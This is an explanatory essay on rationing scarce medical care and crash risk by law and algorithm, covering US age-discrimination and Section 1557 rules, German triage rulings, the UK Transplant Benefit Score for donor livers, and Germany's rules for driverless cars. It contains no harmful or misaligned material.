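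Ignoring how long patients will need treatment can lead to more deaths. Suppose one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days and two others need it for ten days each, one after the other. If each has a 60 per cent chance of survival with it and none without it, treating the first saves 0.6 lives on average and treating the other two saves 1.2. A state that ignores length of treatment accepts that loss so that people who need more care because of age or disability don't automatically come last.

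HHS closed all four cases without finding that a state had broken the law. The Arc, a disability organisation that had helped bring the Alabama complaint, called the Tennessee settlement a national precedent because HHS had for the first time addressed provisions common in many states' plans. No court had ruled on such plans, so the settlement was a precedent only for the officials writing them. The plans were precautions, and Utah's governor did not expect the state to use its plan. The settlements are therefore better evidence of what federal officials would tolerate than of what happened to patients.

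### When US law lets age count

Under the *Age Discrimination Act 1975*, programmes that receive federal money may not exclude people or deny them benefits because of their age. Most US hospitals receive such money through Medicare or Medicaid. But the Act has exceptions, which HHS explains in its *Age Discrimination Act Requirements*.

A hospital may use age as a stand-in for another characteristic if it proves that it meets four conditions. It must need to measure that characteristic to operate normally or to achieve an aim set by statute. Age must actually serve as a measure of the characteristic, and must be a reasonable one. Measuring the characteristic directly for each person must be impractical.

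An age limit of 75 meant to predict survival would probably fail the last condition, because doctors can examine each patient's lungs, kidneys and circulation instead. A prediction model that added age to those measurements would be easier to justify, provided that age made its predictions of death more accurate.

Another exception lets a hospital use a factor other than age that affects age groups unequally, if the factor has "a direct and substantial relationship" to the programme's normal operation or to a statutory aim. Short-term survival probably qualifies, since intensive care exists to keep people alive through a crisis. A hospital could argue that expected life-years also qualify, because medicine also tries to prolong life. Tennessee and Utah agreed in settlements to drop long-term life expectancy as a triage criterion, so nobody tested that argument in court.

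The regulations also exempt some age distinctions that an elected legislature writes into a statute, including those that set criteria for taking part in a programme. So a state legislature has more freedom under this Act to adopt an age limit than a hospital committee or a software company. Disability law and the US Constitution would still constrain the legislature.

### Triage software and Section 1557

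Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination on grounds including age and disability in federally funded health care. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term covers both software and paper flowcharts for triage.

Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use characteristics such as age as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't require them to remove age from these tools. Section 1557 takes its ban on age discrimination from the 1975 Act, so a hospital would presumably rely on the same exceptions.

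The duty to search for risky tools depends on their inputs. It clearly covers a triage model with a field for age, but may not cover one that uses kidney function, past illnesses and a chest scan, even if that model can infer a patient's age quite accurately. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital that had never checked the model for discrimination might not know there was a problem.

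In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended protection to gender identity. The ruling did not affect the section on decision tools, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2 June 2026) confirmed that the other provisions remained in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology pointed out that HHS had reorganised, changed its priorities and removed several compliance resources from its website.

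### Germany's ruling on hijacked aircraft

German law approached triage from a case about shooting down hijacked airliners. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an airliner if hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power for two separate reasons. It held that the constitution did not let the federal parliament authorise military weapons for such an operation, and that killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and human dignity.

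The court reasoned that the people on board are helpless, and that if the state kills them to save people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means and treats them as objects. It held that the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last, rejecting the government's argument that the people on board would die within minutes anyway. It also refused to assume that passengers consent to such a death by boarding a plane, and it doubted that officials on the ground could be sure of what was happening in the air. It judged an aircraft carrying only attackers differently, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it.

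The point about remaining time is a problem for any German rule that counts life-years, but the ruling doesn't forbid choosing between patients. A doctor with one bed and two people waiting has to leave one of them untreated, but kills neither. In March 2020 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, concluded that the state must not put a value on lives or prescribe which to save first, but that doctors could set priorities on medical grounds. It was much more doubtful about taking a ventilator from a patient who still needed it to save somebody else, which is closer to the aircraft case.

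### The 2021 order and section 5c

Germany had no law on triage when the pandemic began. Medical societies recommended choosing patients by their chance of successful treatment, and counted frailty and other serious illnesses as signs of a poor chance. People with severe disabilities complained to the constitutional court that these recommendations left them exposed to discrimination and that parliament had done nothing to prevent it.

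The court agreed in an order of 16 December 2021, which it published 12 days later, as Reuters reported in *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021). The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the court held that the legislature had violated this by failing to act. The duty covers indirect as well as direct discrimination, as the Catholic disability association CBP later emphasised in its *Stellungnahme an das Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2024). The court feared that doctors might automatically link a disability with other illnesses or with a poor chance of recovery. It did not object to choosing patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, and it left the legislature to decide how to provide protection.

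Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. Doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only by a patient's "current and short-term probability" of survival, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* translates it. They could not consider disability, age or frailty. The constitutional clause the court had applied doesn't mention age, so parliament went further than the order strictly required. Two experienced intensive-care doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree, with a third to settle any disagreement.

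Section 5c also banned ex-post triage, which means withdrawing intensive care from one patient to give it to another. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has deteriorated and now has a 0.2 chance of survival, and a new patient arrives who would have a 0.8 chance with the ventilator. Under the ban, the first patient keeps it, and on average 0.6 fewer people survive than if doctors had reassigned it. Doctors might also hesitate to give a bed to a patient with an uncertain prognosis if they could not reassign it later.

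The argument for the ban is that a patient in intensive care should not have to fear losing treatment to someone who arrives later with better prospects. Disabled patients have particular reason to fear this if doctors underestimate their chances. But the ban makes time of arrival decisive among people equally in need, and someone who falls ill a day later has done nothing to weaken their claim to treatment.

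### The decision of 23 September 2025

Fourteen emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged section 5c with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. The constitutional court voided the section on 23 September 2025, with two of the eight judges dissenting, and published the decision on 4 November. Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law students, quotes the main steps in the decision.

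The court began with the doctors' freedom of occupation, which includes the freedom to decide whether and how to treat a patient according to professional standards. Section 5c interfered with that freedom because it prescribed criteria and a procedure. Such interference can be lawful only if the legislature that passed the law had the power to pass it. In Germany the power to legislate belongs to the 16 states unless the constitution gives it to the federation.

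The federal government relied mainly on its power over measures against communicable diseases. The court held that such measures must prevent or contain a disease, whereas section 5c dealt with a consequence of a pandemic. Rules for allocating beds don't stop anyone from being infected. The section also applied to every patient who needed intensive care during the shortage, including those injured in car accidents. Federal powers over public welfare and civil law did not cover the section either. The possible convenience of a single national rule was not enough, because nothing showed that the states couldn't make rules themselves.

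The court did not go on to decide whether short-term survival was the right criterion, whether doctors should ignore age, or whether the ban on withdrawing treatment was justified. It also rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience, because they had described their work only in general terms, without any specific treatment decisions. In the aircraft case, by contrast, the court ruled on dignity even though it had found that parliament lacked the necessary power. German law therefore has no authoritative answer about the criteria in section 5c, though it has one about shooting down aircraft with passengers aboard.

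### Reactions and the work of the states

Doctors' organisations welcomed the result, but not always the reasoning. Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement from Bremen's medical chamber, praised the protection of doctors' freedom but regretted that the court had not examined the rules themselves. The chamber had opposed the ban on ex-post triage since 2022. Hessisches Ärzteblatt's *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in a medical journal, went further and argued that no law could regulate triage, because each case needs its own medical and ethical judgement.

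That position is hard to reconcile with the 2021 order, which still binds the legislature. It would also let two doctors with different views about age or disability give the same bed to different patients.

The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of more than 140 disability organisations, warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that disabled people were unprotected for now and that a patchwork of state laws might follow. *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, criticised the court for first blaming "the legislature" for failing to act and then, four years later, telling the federal parliament that it was not the legislature responsible.

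The court voided section 5c retroactively, so it never had legal force. *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), by the law firm Heuking, advised that doctors must again use their own professional discretion. Prosecutors can't charge doctors merely for departing from section 5c, but could still charge them if their decisions fall below professional standards.

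The states have moved slowly. Two days after the court published its decision, the federal and state disability commissioners urged them to agree on uniform rules (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). In December 2025, Wahlen asked Berlin's government what it planned (*Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). The government replied that all 16 states should have the same rules and that it would help prepare a coordinated bill, but it gave no draft or timetable. A uniform approach to triage was on the agenda of the state health ministers' June 2026 conference (GMK, 2026).

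### Age inside a survival prediction

The wording of section 5c was ambiguous about age, and state laws that copy it will be too. The section listed age among the criteria that do not affect short-term survival, and required doctors to ignore it for that reason. But age does affect survival in many illnesses, certainly in Covid-19. A doctor could therefore read the section as banning any consideration of age, or only its consideration for reasons other than survival.

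The choice between these readings matters because age strongly predicts death. The 4C Mortality Score, which UK researchers developed from the records of Covid-19 patients in hospital, gives people aged 80 or over seven points for age alone, out of a possible 21. The SOFA score, which many US plans use, does not include age. In 2021 Robert Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on Covid-19 patients who needed ventilators. When they compared a patient who died with one who survived, SOFA gave the worse score to the one who died 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Age alone correctly identified the patient who died 66 per cent of the time.

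Suppose a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old have identical organ readings, but their true chances of survival are 0.8 and 0.5. A hospital that uses age to predict survival always chooses the 30-year-old. A hospital that ignores age rates the two equally and tosses a coin, which saves 0.65 lives on average instead of 0.8. Counting life-years would give age more influence than using it only to predict survival. If survival would give the younger patient another 50 years and the older another eight, their scores would be 40 and 4, a ratio of ten to one, compared with 1.6 to one for short-term survival.

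A prediction that uses age can also look accurate and still be unfair. If doctors have often withheld or withdrawn intensive care from older patients, some of those patients died for lack of treatment, and a model trained on their records will underestimate how well older patients do with full treatment. The US program that predicted spending underestimated Black patients' illness in much the same way.

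The weight given to age also depends on how long a period "short-term" survival covers. At ordinary death rates, more than a quarter of 80-year-olds die within five years, compared with fewer than 1% of 30-year-olds. A hospital that predicts survival over five years therefore brings back much of the life expectancy criterion that Tennessee and Utah removed. Predicting survival only to the end of intensive care avoids most of this effect. Software would need an exact period, and whoever chose it would be deciding how much age counted.

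Even when survival is predicted over only a short period, ranking patients by it lets a small difference decide who is treated. If age lowers an older patient's chance from 0.55 to 0.50, they rank below a younger patient who is otherwise the same. The German disability alliance Deutscher Behindertenrat proposed a way to avoid this in its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. Doctors would decide only whether each patient had a real chance of surviving intensive care, and would not compare the chances of those who did. A lottery or order of arrival could then decide who got the bed.

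When two patients have nearly equal chances of survival, the proposed coin toss saves almost as many lives on average as choosing the patient with the better chance. With chances of 0.55 and 0.50, it saves 0.025 fewer lives on average. With chances of 0.9 and 0.3, it saves 0.3 fewer. A hospital could limit that loss by grouping patients into broad bands by chance of survival and drawing lots within each band. Age would then matter only when it moved someone from one band to another, but the hospital would have to decide how wide to make the bands.

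## The algorithm that offers donor livers in the United Kingdom

The UK has used a formula to rank real patients for donor livers since 20 March 2018, whereas most of the triage plans written in 2020 were precautions. The *Transplant Benefit Score* (TBS) estimates how much longer each patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant, and the patient with the highest score usually gets the first offer. The score counts only the next five years of life and tends to rank older patients above younger ones who are equally ill, although nobody assigned patients' lives different weights by age. In 2025 the draft report of a formal review recommended changing how the score uses age.

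### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, calculates a new score for every eligible patient each time a suitable liver becomes available. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and another predicts how long they would survive after receiving that liver. The score is the difference:

TBS = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

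Both models start with a baseline survival curve and adjust it for each patient:

chance of being alive on a given day = (baseline chance)^(relative risk)

If the baseline chance of being alive after a year on the waiting list is 0.5, a patient whose age and test results double the risk has a chance of 0.5², or 0.25. The algorithm adds up a patient's chances for every day of the five years to get the expected number of days alive, which is at most about 1,826. Both models have separate versions for patients with liver cancer.

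*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, which took effect in October 2025, lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, blood tests of liver and kidney function, and the size and number of any tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. An earlier version of the list also included the patient's sex, potassium level and time on the waiting list.

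According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020), the designers chose the original inputs because doctors considered them relevant, and didn't require each one to improve the predictions statistically. Some inputs may also stand in for things that nobody meant to measure. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues point out that hepatitis C can reflect a history of injecting drugs, so a model that uses it might implicitly lower the priority of people likely to inject in future. In the 2020 analysis, hepatitis C did not significantly predict survival after a transplant, so this effect, if any, may have been small.

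### Need, utility or benefit

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant offered livers to hospitals by region, and doctors at each hospital usually chose the patient who seemed to need one most. In November 2013 its Liver Advisory Group set up a working unit to find a better system for adults whose cases were not emergencies. The unit aimed to minimise deaths on the waiting list and to maximise survival from the day a patient joined the list.

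These aims can conflict. If the sickest patients always go first, fewer people may die waiting, but some livers will go to people who die soon after the operation. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals. A system based on need prioritises the patients most likely to die without a transplant. One based on utility favours those likely to live longest after a transplant, and one based on benefit favours those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

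In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the designers compared the three rules. The designers built the survival models from national records, then used a separate group of patients to simulate who would have received livers under each rule. They compared the results with what had happened, counting deaths on the waiting list and years of life. The benefit rule did best by these criteria, and the working unit recommended it in November 2014.

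The unit had to choose its aims before it could use the simulation to find the rule that came closest to them. Most countries, including Australia, still rank patients mainly by urgency, often with the MELD score, which uses blood tests to predict how soon a patient will die without a transplant.

### The five-year limit

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old both match the same liver. The younger patient can expect to live 4.2 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.6 with one. The older patient can expect to live 3.0 years without a transplant and 4.2 with one. The table also gives invented figures for longer periods.

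| Rule | 30-year-old | 65-year-old | First offer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need: years alive without a transplant, out of five (fewest first) | 4.2 | 3.0 | the 65-year-old |
| Utility: years alive with a transplant, out of five | 4.6 | 4.2 | the 30-year-old |
| Benefit over five years, as in the TBS | 4.6 − 4.2 = 0.4 | 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2 | the 65-year-old |
| Benefit over ten years | 9.0 − 7.0 = 2.0 | 7.4 − 3.9 = 3.5 | the 65-year-old |
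| Benefit over a lifetime | 40 − 10 = 30 | 14 − 4 = 10 | the 30-year-old |

The older patient gains three times as much as the younger within five years, but only a third as much over a lifetime. With a ten-year limit, the older patient still gains more, but by a smaller margin.

The five-year limit also caps the younger patient's score. Someone expected to live 4.2 of the next five years without a transplant can gain at most 0.8 years, even if the new liver would last 50, so they cannot outrank anyone who gains more. The score therefore disadvantages people whose disease kills slowly, and if they are young, more of their benefit falls outside the five years.

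A calculation based on lifetime gains would reproduce the older patient's three-to-one advantage only if it counted each of that patient's years nine times as heavily as each of the younger patient's, and no designer proposed such a weight. The analysts of the Clear Skies air pollution bill created a similar effect by assuming that most victims lost five years of life regardless of age.

The designers had a practical reason to predict survival only to five years. They developed the models in 2014 from patients who had joined the list or received transplants between 2006 and 2012, or between 2009 and 2012 for those with liver cancer. Many of these patients had been followed for less than five years, so predicting survival over a lifetime would have required much stronger assumptions.

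NHS Blood and Transplant's public description of the system, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says the change should increase the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers. But because of the limit, the score leaves out any life-years a 30-year-old would gain after the fifth year.

### From a score to a transplant

The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) ranks only some patients. People who will die within days without a transplant come first, followed by several other groups, including children with a rare liver tumour and people who need more than one organ. The system then chooses at random between two lists. Nine times in ten it offers the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, in order of TBS. Otherwise it offers the liver to people with other conditions, such as unbearable itching, in order of waiting time. The proportions reflect how many people join each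 list.

This lottery is between lists, not patients. Once the system has chosen the first list, a tiny difference in scores can determine who gets the offer, because it calculates scores to five decimal places.

Doctors have 45 minutes to respond to an offer. They can decline a liver that looks unsuitable, but they can't accept it for another patient at the same hospital who they think needs it more. Human oversight in this system is therefore mainly a veto, which hospitals use often. One patient was offered 34 livers in seven and a half years, and 68 others were offered at least 11.

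The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a severe brain injury (donation after brain death). Hospitals still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts stopped. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, reports that 2,389 livers offered to a named patient through TBS led to transplants. That is more than a third of the 6,623 transplants from dead donors since the scheme began, although the 2,389 excludes the first wave of Covid-19, when hospitals could choose any urgent patient.

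### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues compared national patient records from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining it, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The designers had hoped for these results.

The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score. The UK began offering these livers nationally at the same time, so a very ill patient in one region could now receive a liver from another. Survival on the list had also been improving for most liver diseases among patients who joined between 2010 and 2016, before the TBS was in use. Allen and colleagues included statisticians from NHS Blood and Transplant and members of the groups that had designed the scheme, so they knew the data in detail but also had an interest in the result.

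The later figures are less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, so it was higher than before in at least one year. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and 9 to 14 per cent after it. The pandemic disrupted some of these years, and four hospitals temporarily closed their adult programmes in the winter of 2020–21. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

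### Why older patients rank higher

In 2024 Attia and colleagues published a study of how the score treats age. They took the records of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease whom doctors in Edinburgh had assessed for a transplant between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the list. The researchers filled in the other details with synthetic data, calculated each patient's predicted survival and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

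| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests, and patients usually need at least 49 to join the waiting list. The two groups were equally ill by this measure and its American and European equivalents, but the older group's median benefit was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger ones needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The systems used in the US and by Eurotransplant, which serves several European countries, did not favour either group.

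Almost all of the difference comes from the first model. It predicts that the older group would die about 600 days sooner without a transplant, while the second model's predictions for the two groups differ by only 26 days. Similarly, in NHS Blood and Transplant's 2020 analysis, age significantly predicted survival on the waiting list but not after a transplant.

Because of the five-year limit, the extra years that younger patients could live beyond that point can't make up the difference. A younger patient with the median prediction of 861 days could gain at most about 965 days, even if certain to survive the full five years after a transplant, which is well below the older group's median score of 1,317. Patients also need a good chance of surviving five years to join the list, so their predictions after a transplant are all close to the maximum, and a score meant to balance need and utility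 mostly measures need.

Older people may die sooner at the same level of liver disease, as the model predicts. But doctors used to choose patients themselves, and if they quickly found livers for younger patients who were getting worse, few of those patients would have died waiting. A model trained on such records would underestimate young people's risk of dying without a transplant. Attia and colleagues warned that biased waiting-list data and short follow-up could make the predictions less accurate.

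Their study shows how the formula ranks people but doesn't measure how many died because of it. Transplant records show that the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly over the period covered by the monitoring report. The waiting list had not simply grown older, because the median age of adults joining it stayed between 54 and 56. According to Attia and colleagues, allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates became similar at all ages.

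Defenders of the score can reasonably count that last result as a success, since it suggests that older patients had been more likely to die waiting. Critics can answer that equal death rates on the list are only one kind of fairness. Those rates don't reflect the decades a young patient may lose by dying, or the years they may spend too ill to work. Someone who accepts the fair innings argument would object even more strongly.

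The formula gave older patients priority because it combined a prediction of the risk of death with a benefit measure that stops after five years. Its coefficient for age describes how age changes that risk, and nobody had to value young people less to produce this result. An auditor who searched only for explicit person weights would have missed this priority.

### Patients with slow but serious disease

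Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) scars the bile ducts and often begins in people's twenties or thirties. A transplant is the only life-saving treatment. People with PSC can wait a long time because the score gives them little credit for years gained after the fifth, and none for relief from exhaustion, itching or repeated infections.

In statements collected by PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, one person described waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to do anything but sleep on the sofa. Another said they had planned to end their life if things got any worse.

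Adding a health score like the one in a QALY would change the calculation. If life in the example above scored 0.5 for both patients while they wait and 0.9 after a transplant, the 30-year-old's benefit over five years would rise from 0.4 to about 2.0 (4.6 × 0.9 − 4.2 × 0.5), and the 65-year-old's from 1.2 to about 2.3. The older patient would still rank first, but by much less. The health score would also introduce the problem that disability groups see in QALYs.

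Some doctors have used the livers outside the scheme to help patients whom the TBS ranks low. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members. But livers from donors whose hearts have stopped carry roughly twice the risk of failing, so if doctors use them to make up for a low score, some younger patients get a transplant sooner by accepting more risk.

### Errors and corrections

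In September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes and accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change affected how many patients appeared in the rankings. The agency removed it on 19 September.

By November 2019 the committee that monitored the scheme was worried about how many offers people with liver cancer were receiving, and the agency agreed to review their access to livers. Statisticians then re-estimated the models using records of patients from 2010 to 2016. Doctors and others in the working group thought the new scores looked right for cancer patients but not for everyone else, so the statisticians added older records.

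They suspected that the problem came from the falling number of deaths on the list. Systems that learn from the results of their own decisions generally face this difficulty. If better allocation saves people who would otherwise have died waiting, later records contain fewer such deaths, and a model trained on them may underestimate the risk of waiting.

The agency started using new estimates on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began. In March 2023 Attia and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* about implausible results from the algorithm, and called for more transparency. They published a reply in July. The patient organisations cited both the letter and the reply when describing an unintended consequence for people with liver cancer and an adjustment meant to correct it. Two years later the organisations were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

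On 23 May 2023 the agency made another correction. It set the coefficient for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, so being in hospital no longer changes their scores. Its statisticians had found the factor statistically significant, but the monitoring committee and a group of advisers decided against using it, possibly because admission depends partly on local practice and free beds as well as on how ill someone is.

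The October 2025 policy still lists inpatient status among the 16 facts about the patient, without mentioning that its weight is zero. It notes that one of the six donor characteristics, the type of donor, currently has no effect. Patients therefore can't learn much about what determines their rank from a list of inputs unless it also gives the size of each effect.

NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme mainly by its results. Allen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had met its objectives, and that the agency was keeping the score up to date and investigating signs that some patients might be at a disadvantage. That answers the charge that nobody was checking, but not the argument about age, because a scheme can reduce deaths on the waiting list and still give too little weight to what happens after five years.

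### The review and its recommendations

In April 2025 the seven patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to use its formal review to reconsider how the score weighted age and to look beyond the five-year limit, now that longer records existed. They also wanted independent experts to examine the algorithm, a clear public explanation of it, and quality of life to be taken into account. In a week, 103 people signed their statement. The organisations accepted that fewer people had died waiting for a transplant since the scheme began.

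The agency presented draft recommendations on 23 September 2025 in two online meetings, one for charities and one for patients, families and the public, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025). PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response six days later, lists the main ones:

- The revised scheme should not use age "as an unadjusted variable".
- The score should measure need, including quality of life and other medical factors as well as UKELD.
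- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.
- The new system should be simpler and easier to update.

According to the draft, there were no well-tested ways to measure quality of life for this purpose, and changes the agency's advisers had agreed to years earlier had still not been made. PSC Support called the delay unacceptable and asked the agency to let hospitals keep choosing who received the other livers until the new scheme had proved fair.

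A score based on need would make the five-year limit matter less, because it would no longer subtract survival without a transplant from survival after one. But it would not by itself help younger patients. In the example, the 65-year-old also ranks first by need, and in the Edinburgh data the waiting-list model produced nearly all of the older group's advantage. The recommendation on age therefore matters more to younger patients than the change from benefit to need.

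The word "unadjusted" is compatible with different rules. The designers could remove age, reduce its effect, or allow it only in combination with another factor, such as the years a patient stands to gain. Removing age will probably mean that more older patients die on the waiting list if age does predict death there, but it will correct an error if the prediction mostly reflects how doctors used to choose patients. Even without age, the model would still include kidney function and type of disease, which both vary with age.

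In November 2025, statisticians were still working out what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the critical studies with Attia, and Mumford heads the agency's transplant statistics team. Manas gave no date for a new score and did not mention age or the five-year limit, so it is unclear whether the agency had changed how it ranked patients as of late 2026.

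## The German rule for driverless cars and how software could follow it

In 2021 Germany passed the first comprehensive national law on cars that drive without a human driver. If such a car can't avoid endangering one person or another, its software must not weight them by personal characteristics. A manufacturer can meet the narrowest reading of this rule by leaving age, sex and similar facts out of the program. It is less clear whether the car may predict how badly a collision would injure each person. Older people are easier to injure, so a car that acted on this prediction would tend to steer away from them and towards younger people, even though nobody had programmed it to weight age.

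### The Ethics Commission's Rule 9

Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it, and its members included lawyers and philosophers. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) analyses the rules about accidents.

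Rule 7 puts protecting people before protecting animals or property. In Rule 8 the commission warned that a choice between one human life and another depends on the situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. A court may find that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but deserves no blame. The court judges one driver after the event, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance for every car.

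Rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in accidents that the car cannot avoid. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", provided that those who create traffic risks don't sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commissioners could not agree on how to reconcile the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce injuries. They cited the 2006 ruling against shooting down hijacked airliners, but thought programming a car was different because programmers don't know who the victims will be. A program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the person it later kills. Suppose a car with failed brakes will hit five people unless it swerves into one, and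 you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of being hit is five in six if the car goes straight and one in six if it swerves.

The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It then suggested that minimising deaths might be permissible when several people were already in immediate danger, but admitted that its discussions were unfinished and recommended more research. Its condition of equal risk is also hard to meet, because someone who always cycles alone will often be the single person and rarely part of the group. A rule that favours groups could therefore raise that cyclist's risk while lowering the average risk.

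### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Parliament made parts of these rules law in July 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- (a) Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account and put human life first.
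- (c) If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not provide for "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

Under clause (b), a car that must hit either a pedestrian or a parked van should hit the van if the car's passengers would survive. The word "further" in clause (c) suggests that once the software has put human life first, it may not distinguish between one person's life and another's.

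The clause may apply more often than the English translations suggest. Kirchmair writes of "harm to human life", while Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, write of a "risk". The German word is *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment, so the clause can apply even when nobody is certain to die. Cars often have to choose whom to put at slightly more risk, but rarely have to choose between two certain deaths.

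The Act allows these cars only in approved areas and requires that a human supervisor, who may be far away, can switch them off. The supervisor could stop a car that was behaving oddly but would hardly have time to intervene in the last second before a crash, so any choice between people has to be built into the software.

### Numbers, passengers and rule-breakers

Parliament neither adopted the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor required cars to save as many people as possible. In the case of the failed brakes, clause (a) seems to favour hitting one person rather than five, but most German legal scholars think the constitutional guarantee of human dignity forbids that trade. Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the commission, think the Act probably forbids it too. They want the state to say so clearly, because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide.

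Kirchmair agrees that companies should not decide, but he doubts that the law should forbid counting lives. A pilot who shoots down an airliner kills everyone on board, whereas a car that swerves usually changes several people's chances of injury. He also points out that every alternative to counting lives needs a justification. A car that always goes straight on may kill the larger group, and over many accidents, choosing at random kills more people than protecting the larger group.

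In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager caused an outcry by suggesting that the company's cars would save their occupants first. Under a decree of June 2022, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people must not treat those people's protection as less important. The decree does not specify whether the car may treat the occupants' protection as less important. The legal scholars Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege argue that a law requiring this would violate the occupants' dignity. If they are right, the car has to treat both groups alike.

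Parliament also left "personal characteristics" undefined. Suppose the car must endanger either a pedestrian crossing against a red light or one waiting on the pavement. Kriebitz and colleagues doubt that obeying the law is a personal characteristic in the way age or ethnicity is. If it isn't, a manufacturer could give the first pedestrian less weight without breaking clause (c).

### How a planner distributes risk

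A driverless car's planner compares many possible paths and repeats the comparison as traffic moves. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one that calculates how each path would spread risk among the people nearby. For every person and every path, it computes:

risk = probability of a collision × harm to that person

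The harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on the chance of serious injury in US crash records. It depends mainly on how suddenly the collision changes a person's speed:

change in speed = (other party's mass / combined mass) × speed at which they meet

If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 15,000-kilogram lorry, the car's speed changes by ten-elevenths of their closing speed and the lorry's by one-eleventh. The model also accounts for which part of the vehicle is hit, and has separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so the model does not distinguish a fatal injury from a serious one that the victim survives.

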